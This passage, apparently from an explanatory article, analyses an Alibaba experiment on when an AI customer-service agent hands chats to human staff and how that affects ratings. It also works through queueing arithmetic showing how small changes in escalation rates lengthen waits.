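The agent saved time without clearly reducing the share of problems solved, but customers liked it less. The last column is a little less reassuring than it looks, because repeat contact rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points for the agent's chats, and a second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found a significant increase.

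Staff did slightly better on their own chats because they switched away from them less often. Wang and colleagues see this as a benefit of having the agent take some of the work. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba gave staff a quality bonus for chats the agent couldn't take but paid for the others by volume alone, so staff had a financial reason to concentrate on their own chats.

### Three kinds of handoff

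The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision, and a worker took over in 65 percent of them, a high share for problems chosen because an agent could solve them. To see how these chats turned out, the researchers matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
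|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the agent handed off a chat only because it had reached its limits, customers were about as satisfied as if they had spoken to a person all along, though the chat took longer. This is good evidence that an agent can start a conversation and pass it to a person without making customers less satisfied.

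For customers whom the software flagged as frustrated, chats took 50% longer, more of them had to make contact again, and ratings fell by almost a point. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings fell by less, and repeat contact may have gone down.

In the last row, customers who never reached a person gave low ratings, although they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the agent communicated. Some may also have needed a person without the software detecting it. Either way, better handoffs wouldn't have removed all the dissatisfaction.

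### Why the late handoffs went worse

The software usually flagged frustration late in a chat, while workers who stepped in unprompted did so much earlier. The averages imply that frustrated customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the agent before the handoff, compared with three or four in the other two groups. After that many rounds, a customer has less patience left for even a good employee. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps the problem fixable.

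They also think workers gave up on these customers. After taking over from the agent, workers sent frustrated customers an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten in the other groups. In a language model's ratings, these messages were less proactive and less likely to offer solutions, but just as empathetic.

The drop in effort is real but small, and it may have other causes. The agent may already have collected the facts, leaving the worker less to ask, or an angry customer may have cut the conversation short. The researchers also cite the worker's smaller share of the conversation as a sign of low effort, but a late handoff reduces that share regardless of effort.

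Selection could explain much of the difference in outcomes. Alibaba randomly decided which workers got the agent, but not which chats were handed over, or when. The software selected the frustrated group for their frustration, and some of these customers would have been just as angry with a person, for instance because the shop's policy ruled out the refund they wanted. Matching on 12 facts about the customer, the worker and the chat couldn't ensure that control customers were equally annoyed, since much of the annoyance developed during the conversation. Part of the 0.93-point fall therefore probably reflects who these customers were.

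Workers who stepped in early may likewise have picked chats they could rescue. A minority of customers left ratings, and the comparison for frustrated customers had only 446 of them. Half of the chats in that comparison were controls.

Alibaba could separate the effects of timing and selection with another experiment. As soon as the software detected mild frustration in a chat, it could randomly assign the chat either to a person immediately or to the agent to continue, with half going to each. Until a company runs this test, handing chats over earlier is a reasonable choice supported by some evidence. The agent in the original experiment dates from 2024, so the share of chats that need a person may have changed since.

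Agents that do longer tasks also miss early chances to ask for help. A different team, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University, examined 95 failed runs and found that 72 percent contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88 percent of those, no agent acted on the evidence. The researchers also cite tests in which a tool returned faulty results. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 percent of trials, but flagged a wrong value that looked plausible in only 59 percent. The wrong kettle order would be the second kind of fault, because it looks like a normal order.

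### One more case an hour

An early decision to escalate helps only if someone is free to take the case. Suppose one employee receives all the shop's handoffs and can finish ten an hour. With λ cases arriving per hour and μ as the number the employee can finish, the average wait before the employee starts on a case is

λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ)) hours

At eight arrivals an hour, the average wait is 8 ÷ (10 × 2) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. At nine, it is 9 ÷ (10 × 1) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes. The employee has spare time in both cases, but not when several customers arrive together, and a busy employee has few gaps in which to catch up afterwards.

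The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, that their lengths vary widely around the six-minute average (following an exponential distribution), and that the employee takes them in order. It also assumes that nobody gives up and that the pattern lasts long enough for the queue to settle. If every case took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long, 12 and 27 minutes. Customers who give up also shorten the queue, but the shop should not want to shorten it that way. An afternoon rush would lengthen the queue.

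A small change in how often the agent escalates can make the wait for an employee much longer. If the agent receives 80 requests an hour and escalates 10 percent of them, eight reach the employee. If a new model escalates just over 11 percent, nine do, and the average wait more than doubles.

The £5 in the escalation rule covers the employee's time but not the time customers spend waiting. With eight arrivals an hour, customers wait a combined 3.2 hours for each hour the shop is open, and with nine they wait 8.1. The ninth case therefore adds almost five hours of waiting, most of it for other people. When the queue is long, L is much higher than £5, so the agent should keep more of the cheap cases it has permission to settle.

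At nine arrivals an hour, a second employee sharing the same queue would cut the average wait from 54 minutes to about a minute and a half. Each employee would then be free for more than half the day, which looks wasteful to a manager who measures how busy staff are. They could use that time to check a random sample of the refunds that the agent settled alone.
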